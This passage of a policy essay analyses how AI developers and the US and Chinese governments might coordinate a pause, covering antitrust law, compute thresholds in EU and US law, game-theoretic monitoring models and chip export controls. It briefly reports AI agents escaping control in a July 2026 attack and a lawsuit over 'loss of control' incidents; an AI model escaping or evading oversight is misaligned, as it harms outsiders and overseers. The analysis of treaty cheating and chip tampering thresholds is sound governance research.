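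The second payoff table supports his argument, since a developer that holds back while its rival releases gets 0. But the clause relaxes the promise too easily to protect joint restraint. OpenAI's clause at least applies only after a competitor has released something. Anthropic's depends on the company's belief about its own lead. Taken by itself, it would let two evenly matched companies both go ahead even though neither had released anything dangerous, which is when a promise to hold back would matter most.

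Anthropic's older promise already had an exception before the change. From October 2024, the company could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protection. Critics therefore go too far when they take the change as proof that companies' safety promises are worthless, a reaction reported in the essay *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The new policy also adds some checks. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that if Anthropic goes ahead partly because its own model adds little to the existing risk, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report. The trust is a separate body that Anthropic set up to hold it to its public mission. The board and the trust are both part of Anthropic's own governance, and neither represents its competitors.

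### If one model fails, everyone pauses

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023 that developers make one another's results binding. Felstead summarizes their scheme, called coordinated pausing, in five steps:

1. Evaluators test advanced models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it, pauses work on similar models, and doesn't publish related research.
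3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause their work on similar models too.
4. Researchers study the dangerous capability and put safeguards in place.
5. Developers resume once they meet agreed safety thresholds.

The third step addresses the temptation shown in the second payoff table. A developer whose model fails knows that its competitors will also stop, so it loses less by reporting the result honestly. But a developer with no failing model has to stop work because another developer's model failed, and it may suspect a struggling rival of using a failed test to slow the leaders.

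Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to set this up. They differ in how strongly they bind developers and in how likely they are to break US competition law:

| Version | What makes developers pause | Legal risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | A contract among developers | Considerable |
| Mutual auditor | Separate contracts with one auditor, who notifies everyone of a failure | Uncertain |
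| Legal requirement | Legislation or regulation | None for obeying it |

METR already does part of the mutual auditor's job. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, several developers gave it access to their most capable internal models. Each developer received a private report and decided which of its confidential information METR could publish. METR now also has agreements to assess models inside Anthropic and OpenAI. These arrangements do not include a promise by each company to stop when another's model fails.

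### Whether competitors may agree to slow down

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law on agreements between competitors, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, an approach called the rule of reason. But they normally condemn agreements to fix prices or restrict output without considering the benefits. Felstead considers a contract to pause AI development risky because a court could treat it as a plain restriction of output. An independent auditor and objective tests might persuade a court to weigh the benefits.

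The question became urgent in September 2026, when Dario Amodei asked the US government for a "narrow waiver" so that companies could discuss certain safety matters. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a broader request to Congress and regulators for an exemption covering a coordinated slowdown. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that an antitrust lawsuit that month accused the four companies of having already illegally agreed to slow down.

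Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said people should be "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that ask for an antitrust exemption while also lobbying for regulation, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He suspected that they wanted to keep out new competitors. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said his company was already discussing safety with Anthropic and Google and didn't need an exemption to do so.

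Some of this disagreement comes from treating discussions about safety as if they were agreements to slow down. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cites a 2014 government statement that competitors can generally share technical information about cyber threats. Sharing test methods and newly found weaknesses in AI models fits that precedent fairly well, but the article warns that the statement may not protect agreements on pace or release dates. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* likewise finds that existing law offers only partial protection.

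Lawyers also disagree about whether a safety pause reduces output. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports that David Lawrence, a former policy director in the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks an agreement that prevents a catastrophe increases output and is lawful. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge replies that competition economists look first at whether an agreement cuts production, whatever its purpose. He thinks the companies should have presented any delay as a side effect of developing common safety procedures. That argument would be stronger in court, but a mutual pause would still require each company to stop because of another's test result.

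A shared safety standard can harm competition if companies agree not to exceed it. The European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion after they worked together on cleaner exhausts and then agreed to do no better than the law required. AI developers could face the same legal problem if they made a similar agreement about safeguards.

Felstead suggests several ways to reduce the risk. Companies could ask the Justice Department in advance how it would view a particular agreement. The department and the Federal Trade Commission could also replace the general guidelines on cooperation between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024. Neither step would stop customers or other companies from suing. Congress could give firmer protection by amending a 1993 law on joint research to cover pauses with defined triggers, a time limit and outside review. The question was still open in November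 2026, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether companies needed special protection at all.

### Thresholds in European and American law

If a law requires companies to pause, they don't need an agreement among themselves. The main AI laws in Europe and the United States do less than that. They use training compute to decide which developers have duties:

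| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | More than 10²⁵ FLOP, or designation by the European Commission | More than 10²⁶ FLOP; the main duties also require annual revenue above $500 million | Largely the same as California's |
| Whom it reaches | Developers that put such models on the EU market, wherever they are based | Large developers operating in California | Large developers whose models are built or used in New York |
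| Main duties | Test models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents within 15 days | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Fines possible from | August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

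A developer that trains a model above the limit must do more testing and reporting, but may still finish and sell it. None of the three laws sets a test score at which every developer must hold a model back. But European officials can require a developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict a model, or withdraw it from the market.

California can fine a large developer that breaks its own published framework, which makes a voluntary promise enforceable. But the state enforces whatever the company wrote, so a company whose framework allows weaker safeguards when a competitor goes ahead can use that exception without breaking the framework.

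The fines also differ greatly in size relative to what a developer could gain. For a company with revenue of $50 billion a year, the maximum European fine would be $1.5 billion, or about 11 days of revenue, while a single Californian fine of $1 million would be about ten minutes of revenue. A company that expected a large profit from releasing early would hardly notice the Californian fine, although many violations or a damaging court case could cost it much more. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over what its attorney general described as 80 incidents showing a "loss of control".

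### Models that stay inside the company

The European law can bind American and Chinese developers that want to sell in Europe, much as access to New York and London could be used to put pressure on Japanese banks. A developer might test all its models to European standards, since building a separate version for one market is expensive.

That influence is much weaker over a model that the developer never sells. The European law generally doesn't cover models that a company uses only internally, if they aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights in the EU. A developer could keep its most capable model for research, use it to build the next one, and sell only weaker models to Europeans.

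Internal models can still harm outsiders. According to Holland & Knight's account, the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face involved about 1,200 escaped AI agents, roughly 95% of which were running an internal OpenAI research model. A test required only before sale would not have applied to that model.

California's law goes further by requiring large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. But the law doesn't oblige a company to stop using a model because of what it reports, and the state can't demand a summary from a developer with no business there. If a model never leaves a foreign company's data centre, a threshold is effective only if the company consents to it or the government of the country where it operates enforces it.

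## A pause between the United States and China

No company can stop a developer in another country from building a model in private, but the American and Chinese governments together have authority over nearly all the leading developers. By late November 2026, the two governments had agreed to talk about AI and to keep humans in charge of some military decisions. They had not agreed to limit compute or slow development.

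### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In May 2024, US and Chinese officials met in Geneva for their first government talks on AI, according to the *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal* in the newsletter Sinocism. That November in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. *The Window Before the Workarounds* (China Focus, 2026) starts from this agreement. After the Lima meeting, official talks on AI safety lapsed for about two years.

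President Trump and Xi revived them in Washington in September 2026, and each government published its own account. The Chinese text, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), sets up a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" for exchanging views on risks and benefits, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The American text, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), makes the same two commitments but uses Trump's preferred term for the technology, "super intelligence". The White House said both leaders had agreed to use that term, but it does not appear in the Chinese list. Neither passage defines an incident or sets a deadline for reporting one. The next exchange was due by November.

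The leaders discussed military AI when they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that both had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No written statement from the talks includes this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In Xinhua's account, relayed in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi said more generally that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Trump also said that he and Xi both wanted at least minimal safeguards, but when asked what those would be, he replied that they hadn't gone into definitions (Realitatea's *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*).

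These commitments concern how governments use AI and how they talk about it. Either country could keep all of them and still train the largest model it can afford. Bessent said that the Shenzhen understanding would not affect the competition for AI supremacy.

### What a verified pause would involve

Plan A, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, involves a much more demanding agreement. The United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 once AI matches top human experts, and resume in 2040. During the pause, each country declares its chips, inspectors count them and audit the data centres, and developers train models only in audited clusters.

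Gan uses an economic model to ask whether two governments would keep a pause like this voluntarily. In the model, one country leads the other by six months. Both stop capability research during the pause but continue safety research.

If the leader stopped alone, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, twice as long as the gap suggests. In the model, 81% of the follower's progress at the start comes from ideas that spread from the leader. As the follower gets closer, it has less left to learn from the leader and has to rely on its own slower research.

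A leader can therefore pause alone for up to a year without losing its lead. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause by the leader cuts the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 29%, and a pause by both countries cuts it to 27%. But an agreement allows a longer pause, which cuts the chance to 7% if it lasts 24 months and to 2.3% if it lasts 36.

Those low figures assume that the first country to develop very advanced AI also removes the danger from the other, for example by using its AI for defence. If the second country goes on to reach the same level with its own weaker safety research, a 24-month joint pause leaves a 79% chance of catastrophe. To get the full benefit, the two governments would also have to agree on what happens after the pause.

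### What each country stands to gain

Gan gives each country a value of 1 for surviving and an additional 4 for controlling the most advanced AI. If both pause or both race, they share control equally. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one develops alone and 40% if both race.

| Outcome for a country | Calculation | Payoff |
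|---|---|---|
| It develops alone (breakout) | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause (cooperation) | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other develops | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

The two countries face the same temptation as two developers deciding whether to release a risky model. Without monitoring, both race and get a payoff of 1.0 each, although both would prefer the 2.5 from a joint pause.

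Monitoring can change this if a country that discovers a breakout still has time to restart its own programme. The threat to restart is credible because the country's payoff would be 1.0 from racing and only 0.6 from waiting. In Barrett's model, by contrast, threats to punish a violation are not credible because countries would rather forgive it.

### How much monitoring is enough, and how much is too much

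Gan measures monitoring by *m*, the average number of times a month that it would expose a country that was cheating. The response window, *w*, is the number of months in which exposure would still be useful. The least monitoring that deters cheating follows from the payoffs:

1. A country that cheats gets 1.0 if the other discovers it in time and 3.2 if not. If the chance of timely discovery is *q*, it can expect 3.2 − 2.2*q*.
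2. Complying pays 2.5, so cheating doesn't pay if *q* is at least 0.7 ÷ 2.2, or about 32%.
3. If discoveries come at random, the chance of at least one within the window is 1 − *e*^(−*mw*). That reaches 32% when *mw* = ln(2.2 ÷ 1.5) = 0.383.
4. *m* therefore has to be at least 0.383 ÷ *w*.

Monitoring also has a maximum, because each country has to pay for it. Gan sets the cost to each at 27*m*. A country will sign only if 2.5 − 27*m* is at least the 1.0 it would get from racing, so *m* can be no more than 1.5 ÷ 27, or 0.0556.

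The minimum and maximum are equal when 0.383 ÷ *w* = 0.0556, or when the window is 6.89 months. If the window is shorter, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost more than the agreement is worth to either country.

A 32% chance of discovery is low for a treaty meant to prevent a catastrophe. About two in three secret programmes would succeed, and the agreement would hold only because neither government thought cheating was worth the risk. Even if both countries spent as much on monitoring as they were willing to, their chance of catching a breakout within the initial 12-month window would be only 49%. A government that insisted on 90% would need monitoring that cost it about 5.2, more than three times what it gains from cooperating.

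### Why the window shrinks while nobody advances

Both countries keep adding chips during the pause. Compute doubles every six months, and research speed grows with the square root of compute, so research speed doubles every year. A secret programme that starts later therefore makes the same progress in less time.

Suppose a country would need 12 months of secret work, relying only on its own research, if it started on the first day of the pause. If it waited a year, it would start at twice the speed and need only about seven months. The follower's time falls more slowly in Gan's main example, because extra chips don't speed up the spread of the leader's ideas:

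| Months into the pause | Response window in months | Least monitoring that deters (*m*) | Payoff after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

By month 24 the countries could still deter cheating, but the agreement would be worth only 0.70 to each, and both would rather race, which is worth 1.0. The agreement can hold only until month 18.9, when the window reaches the critical 6.89 months. The leader's models keep the same lead throughout.

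A fixed inspection standard would fail for the same reason. Inspectors who could reliably find a secret programme within ten months would be fast enough at the start, but not a year later, when the follower would need only 8.6 months to overtake the leader.

Gan takes growth in compute as given, but the two governments could limit that too. If they froze their stocks of chips along with their AI models, the window in this model would stay at 12 months, and the agreement would not run out for this reason. A cap on chips would therefore make a pause on training last longer, even if the chips alone did no harm.

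### What moves the end date

Gan recalculates the last date at which the agreement can hold under several changes to a proposed 36-month pause:

| Change | Last month |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| A country needs two months to restart its programme | 10.9 |
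| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |

Matched safety research makes cooperation safer. In Gan's simulation, it reduces the risk remaining after a 36-month joint pause by about a third. Applying this reduction to the payoffs raises the value of cooperation from 2.5 to 2.6. Each country is then less tempted to cheat and willing to pay more for monitoring, so a window of 5.44 months is enough. Inspectors would also have to check the safety research, but the longer date is worth having as long as this adds less than 27% to the cost of monitoring.

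If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation doesn't fail at month 31.8. By then, the pause would end before the follower could catch up, and the model no longer applies. In a longer pause, Gan's equations imply that the window would become too short at about month 37. Plan A's pause lasts 60 months, so it would need something more than cheaper inspections, such as a limit on chips.

### Testing the payoffs

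Gan points out that no evidence guides the values of survival and control. The results of changing them can be worked out from the same formulas. In this table, survival is still worth 1 and the monitoring cost stays the same:

| Value of control | Chance of discovery needed | Last month |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21% | About 30 |
| 4 | 32% | 18.9 |
| 8 | 50% | About 11 |
| 16 | 60% | About 17 |

If control were worth only 2, neither country would be tempted to break out, because it would gain no more than by cooperating. As control becomes more valuable, cheating becomes more attractive, so monitoring has to catch more of it. But when control is very valuable, a safer way of sharing it is also worth much more, and the countries will pay for much more monitoring. This is why the date moves later again when control is worth 16.

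These payoffs also reflect less danger than Gan's own simulation, where a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. If governments believed that figure, a country that discovered a breakout would at first rather wait than join the race, so its threat to restart would not be credible. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research, and the agreement can then hold from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If development at full speed carried a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, the threat would be credible from the start, but cooperation would be worth so little that the agreement would fail almost at once. A government's estimate of the danger therefore strongly affects whether it can make a deal, and a higher estimate does not always make a deal easier.

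Gan also assumes that monitoring never produces a false alarm. For most of the 1980s, the United States accused the Soviet Union of violations that were probably measurement errors. A similar mistake during an AI pause could make a country restart when nobody had cheated. Even with perfect monitoring, racing remains an equilibrium, because a country that expects the other to cheat will cheat too.

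### What would make a breakout decisive

The leader could cheat too. Gan's main example gives the follower a fixed 12 months to respond, but the leader's chips are also multiplying. If a breakout requires the leader to secretly make as much progress as in its first 12 months at full speed, the follower's time to respond shrinks faster than the leader's, and the agreement can last only until month 12.4. If the breakout succeeds only when the leader reaches the end of the 18-month takeoff period, the limit stays at month 18.9.

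A bigger question is whether overtaking the leader's paused models would benefit the follower. In Gan's example, a follower that cheated from the first day would overtake a leader that paused for the full 36 months. But the leader would restart with better research and still be the first to surpass human experts in every field, at month 39.6. If only reaching that level first matters, the follower gains nothing from its temporary lead. The time it needs to overtake the leader matters only if a country could use such a lead before then, perhaps for a cyberattack that disabled its rival's data centres.

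When the two countries are closer in capability, there is less time before the follower catches up. A follower six months behind that had as much compute as the leader, and learned nothing from it, would catch up in 4.4 months. At Gan's baseline monitoring cost, no agreement could hold even on the first day, though one could begin if monitoring cost half as much. Two countries with equal compute and equally capable models could sustain a pause for 12.4 months if winning required a 12-month lead, but could not sustain one at all if a six-month lead were enough. In this model, China's shortage of advanced chips therefore makes a pause easier, and progress in making its own chips would make one harder.

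### Guarantees built into the chips

Cheaper monitoring helped Gan's agreement more than any other change, and some researchers hope the chips themselves can provide it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes AI chips with an extra processor that can prove what the chip has been used for or make it follow agreed rules. The processor and chip would sit inside a tamper-resistant case.

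Neither country would trust a processor designed by the other. Aarne and Petrie suggest using two, one from each side, with the chip locking itself if their outputs differ. Alternatively, each country could build the protective case for the other's chips, since it would want the case to be hard to open. Letting a rival supply the processor would be riskier, because a hidden flaw might let the rival restrict the other country's chips.

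Aarne and Petrie also conclude that such agreements could be stable "given reasonable parameters", but their model uses simple payoffs and treats each country as either complying or not. A bigger prize raises the chance of discovery needed to deter cheating, so a guarantee that is good enough at one level of stakes may fail at a higher one. With Gan's other numbers, the required chance never exceeds 70%, however large the prize, because a country that is caught still gets its share of control in the race.

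Those percentages can be compared with the chance of detection under one proposed safeguard, in which inspectors would take apart about one in every 1,000 finished chips. If a state had tampered with *n* chips, the chance of inspectors picking at least one would be 1 − 0.999^*n*, or 63% for 1,000 chips. If inspection always revealed tampering, a state that tampered with the 29,000 H100s needed for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days would almost certainly be discovered. But it could tamper with about 380 chips before its risk of discovery reached 32%. At 40% of peak speed, that many H100s could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit proposed by Scher and colleagues, in about 11 weeks. Sampling would therefore protect a high compute cap much better than a low one.

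It would barely protect a finished model, because a thief might need to compromise only one device to copy it. Aarne and Petrie propose adding factory guards, chip tracking and searches by intelligence agencies. Their plan would also have to deal with the powerful chips already sold without any guarantee, because a state could put them in a hidden data centre.

If chips only report what they have done, the other country still has limited time to respond. Chips that block forbidden training jobs would remove much of that problem, but governments would have to accept rules they could not override in an emergency.

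### Whether China would accept second place

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that China will not accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States should be prepared to threaten "throttling" to secure a deal that restrains both countries.

Public statements support the view that China would refuse a pause. Foreign Minister Wang Yi said after the September summit that fairness between the two countries means "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage", according to *Visit Chalks Out Path to More Stability*, a paid Chinese supplement in the Los Angeles Times. Bessent said in November that American laboratories needed to keep their technological lead. A pause that froze the present gap would preserve that lead, which Bessent wants and Wang objects to.

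Gan's model gives a reason for the objection. Suppose the leader would get 60% of the control in a race. If a pause preserved that share, the follower would gain less from signing and more from cheating, so the agreement could last only until month 2.9. If the follower's share fell below about 38%, the agreement could not hold even at the start. If the agreement instead promised both countries equal control, by the same formulas it could last until about month 17. The leader would give up some of its advantage and still do better than by racing.

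The United States could achieve something similar by restricting trade or chips and lifting the restrictions only while China kept the agreement. If the restrictions reduced China's payoff from a race from 1.0 to 0.5, the window needed to deter China would fall from 6.89 to about 5.4 months, and the agreement could last until about month 26. This assumes that the restrictions cost the United States nothing, which is unlikely given how much the two countries trade.

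The pressure has to stop when China signs. If it left China with a smaller share of control even inside the agreement, it would have the opposite effect, as in the 60% case. Chinese officials may not believe it would stop. The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026) reports that an account linked to China's state broadcaster has warned that safety talks could become another way to contain the country. Each new restriction that Washington justifies by national security makes this warning more believable. China also retaliated effectively in the 2025 trade war, after which Trump backed down, according to GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate*.

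The United States could also make cheating harder by slowing the follower directly. In Gan's model, the follower takes 12 months to catch up. Halving the growth of its research capacity lengthens that to 13.3 months, and halving the rate at which it learns from the leader lengthens it to 14.9. Better security at American laboratories might therefore delay China longer than tighter limits on chips, and China would have less reason to object to it.

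### Reasons not to sign

The Korea Times piece argues against a package deal. It proposes that the two governments show each other what they fear about AI and what they are doing about it, and keep this separate from their economic rivalry. That would rule out Salib's bargain, which depends on linking the two. The more modest plan is much easier to agree on, and better information might stop each side from speeding up because of a false rumour. But in Gan's game, both countries race even when each knows exactly what the other is doing, so openness alone would not remove the reason to develop faster.

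ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that the United States may not need an agreement. It estimates that China is six to seven months behind, and that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese companies could not follow closely behind American ones. Like AI Futures Project, it predicts that a slowdown in the United States would slow Chinese companies too. It predicts that limits on American compute would shrink the US lead but not eliminate it, and that longer delays before release would leave the gap about the same.

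Gan's model partly supports this view. A leader that uses about 0.85% of its compute for capability research can stay ahead until it finishes. But a country that slows down alone mainly reduces the danger from its own laboratories and does little to make the follower's AI safe. If the leader uses 5% of its compute for capability research and 25% for safety while the follower races, the chance of catastrophe falls from 80% to 41%, and about three quarters of the remaining danger comes from the follower.

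Trump objects to slowing down at all. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that he said after the September summit that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". In Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA. He might still accept a narrow deal, but a verified pause would require inspectors in American data centres and limits on American companies.

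### What other countries could do

If the United States and China paused, developers elsewhere could catch up. Scher and colleagues guessed that the next country would probably need a couple of years to do so. That is longer than Gan's 18.9 months, so a short pause might well end before an outsider caught up. But it is much shorter than Plan A's five years. Members of a longer pause would become less willing to hold back as the outsider advanced, as with the missile treaty that left out China.

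Other countries could also help a member cheat. China's companies already rent computing power abroad. GZERO Media reports that in mid-November the US government restricted overseas data centres that supply them with large amounts of computing power, and required licences for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. If China secretly rented foreign compute equal to a fifth of its research chips, its own research would speed up by about 10%. In Gan's model, China would then catch up about 0.6 months sooner. One such arrangement would be tolerable, but several could use up the margin on which the agreement depends.

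The host countries would therefore have to let inspectors in, even if they had no plans to build advanced AI. The United States and China have each begun to organize other countries, though neither has asked them to admit inspectors. AI Central's *Tug-of-War* reports that China's World AI Cooperation Organization began with 29 members and that 24 countries have joined Pax Silica, an American-led group concerned with chips and raw materials. Only Kazakhstan belonged to both. A joint inspection system would need the cooperation of countries in each group and of some in neither.

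### Whether each government can bind its companies

The US government showed in June 2026 that it could act quickly against a leading developer, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order stayed in place for about 18 days. MacCarthy (2026) argues in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* that export controls have become an unofficial licensing system for American models. China is moving in the same direction. It already reviews models before release to control their output, and MacCarthy thinks it could easily adapt that system to safety.

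But both systems control who may use a model, not whether a company may train it. The September accord with American companies is voluntary and sets no limit on training. A binding compute cap would probably need a new law, and a treaty would need the approval of two thirds of the Senate, which rejected the nuclear test ban treaty in 1999. The next president could cancel an agreement that rested only on a president's orders. Some members of Congress want to go further than the president, including Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, who has called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development.

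China's government probably has more direct power over its companies, but outsiders know less about what those companies do. Only five of ten leading Chinese developers published safety test results with any release in the year before September 2026, according to the research group Concordia AI. American inspectors would start with little information to check a declaration against.

If only one government controls its AI companies, those companies can also lose customers to the other country's. Some American businesses switched to Chinese models when Anthropic's were suspended. One start-up, Lindy, moved all its traffic to DeepSeek. A joint pause would reduce this loss because neither country's developers could offer a newer model, but customers could still switch to cheaper existing models.

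Either government might also break the agreement by ordering every company to stop while continuing the work itself in a military laboratory, where inspectors would have the most trouble getting access. The Shenzhen understanding covers military AI but gives neither country a right to inspect the other's military computers.

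## Controlling chips through a few supplying countries

A military laboratory that keeps inspectors out still needs chips, and almost all advanced AI chips depend on companies in the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the United States. If the governments of those five places worked together, they could limit other countries' compute without asking those countries to sign an agreement. The United States has been trying to limit China's compute in this way since October 2022.

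### From the lithography machine to the finished chip

A lithography machine uses light to print circuit patterns on a disc of silicon. Chipmakers print the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only one company makes machines that do this. They then build up the circuits by depositing thin layers and etching parts of them away, largely with American and Japanese equipment. An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep it in use. Packaging joins the processor and memory into one unit.

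| Step | Main companies | Home governments |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands |
| Fabrication of advanced processors | TSMC | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Taiwan |
| Design and sale of finished chips | Nvidia, AMD, Google with Broadcom, Amazon | United States |

Koopmanschap and Barten think so few companies are involved in making AI chips that governments could track every new chip from the factory onwards, or stop production altogether. They also believe nobody can yet hide a factory for such chips, because it would be too large and complex.

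The United States dominates only the last step. It fully makes about 10% of the chips it needs, counting chips of all kinds, according to a presidential document in the Federal Register (2026). Its controls therefore depend on other governments' cooperation, or on its power over foreign companies that use American technology.

### Three countries and the machines that make chips

On 7 October 2022, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted sales to China of both advanced chips and the equipment for making them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) recounts this first step. Japan and the Netherlands followed in 2023 with rules of their own:

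| | United States | Japan | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | October 2022, extended in 2023 and 2024 | July 2023 | September 2023, extended in 2024 |
| Equipment | Many kinds, if meant for advanced chip factories | 23 kinds, including cleaning, deposition and etching machines | Advanced immersion lithography and some deposition machines, with EUV kept out of China since 2019 |
| Destinations | Mainly China and other countries under a US arms embargo | Most countries, with easier terms for friendly ones | All countries outside the EU |
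| Work by its citizens | Restricts Americans who help advanced Chinese factories | No similar rule | No similar rule |

Immersion lithography is the generation before EUV. A factory can use it to make fairly advanced chips by printing each layer several times, but this is slower and wastes more chips.

The rules did not match at first. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) added equipment a year after the first American rule, and a legal commentary, Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, describes this as an apparent attempt at parity with Japan and the Netherlands. Chinese factories used the delay to buy equipment early. According to ASML's quarterly results, China's share of its machine sales rose from 8% in the first quarter of 2023 to 46% in the third, as the Dutch rule was taking effect. Much of this was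 older equipment that remained legal to sell.

A supplier's refusal to sell a machine matters less if someone else makes the same one. The Netherlands can keep EUV machines out of China by itself because ASML is the only company that makes them. But American and Japanese companies both make etching and deposition machines. Suppose one company in each country sells $2 billion of similar machines a year to Chinese factories. If only the American company stops, it loses $2 billion a year in sales, and the Japanese company could in time sell $4 billion, leaving the factories with as many machines as before. If both stop, each loses $2 billion a year, but the factories get none of these machines.

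A group of supplying countries therefore has the most control over a production step that depends on a single maker. At other steps, every maker of a usable substitute has to take part. The United States can pressure a reluctant maker by claiming authority over foreign machines made with American technology. It did so in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), which also restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The rule exempted equipment from Japan and the Netherlands, which gave both governments a reason to keep their own controls in place.

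The controls also have gaps inside China. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, is building its own factories and that export controls do not cover all of them. A supplier allowed to sell to one Chinese factory but not another has to trust that the equipment stays where it was delivered.

### What China may buy and rent

The United States has changed its rules on finished chips several times. Nvidia designed slower chips to fit the 2022 limits, and the bureau changed the limits in 2023 to cover them. Nvidia then designed the H20, which the US government restricted in April 2025 and allowed again in July. The Chinese government then restricted imports of the chip.

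In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allowed sales of the more powerful H200 to China, subject to case-by-case review, a volume cap and testing in the United States. Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the rule could permit exports of up to one million chips. An H200 has about the same processing speed as an H100, so a million of them would have increased the compute China had at the end of 2025 by about half. The estimate does not measure how many chips China received.

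Chinese companies could also rent chips that they were not allowed to buy. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) explained in May that this was legal even when the data centre was in the United States. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts the practice. Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

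The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation:

- One H100 counts as 989 × 16, or about 15,800 units.
- 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s.

VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* gives about 330 of Nvidia's newer chips as the equivalent of 760 H100s. At 40% of peak speed, 760 H100s would need more than ten years for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, but about four months to match the run that produced DeepSeek-V3. The rule counts data centres separately unless they are linked, so a company might rent smaller amounts of computing power from several unconnected ones. That would do little for a single large training run, but it would help with serving customers and running experiments.

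The rule requires a licence to export chips to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries, but exempts sales to American companies if the exporter meets reporting rules. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies. If a foreign data centre can't supply enough information about its customers, the exporter has to assume a violation.

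The rule may not survive a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had previously advised that export law did not cover renting out computing capacity. The bureau had also asked Congress to extend its powers. The House passed a bill to do so in January 2026, but it has not become law.

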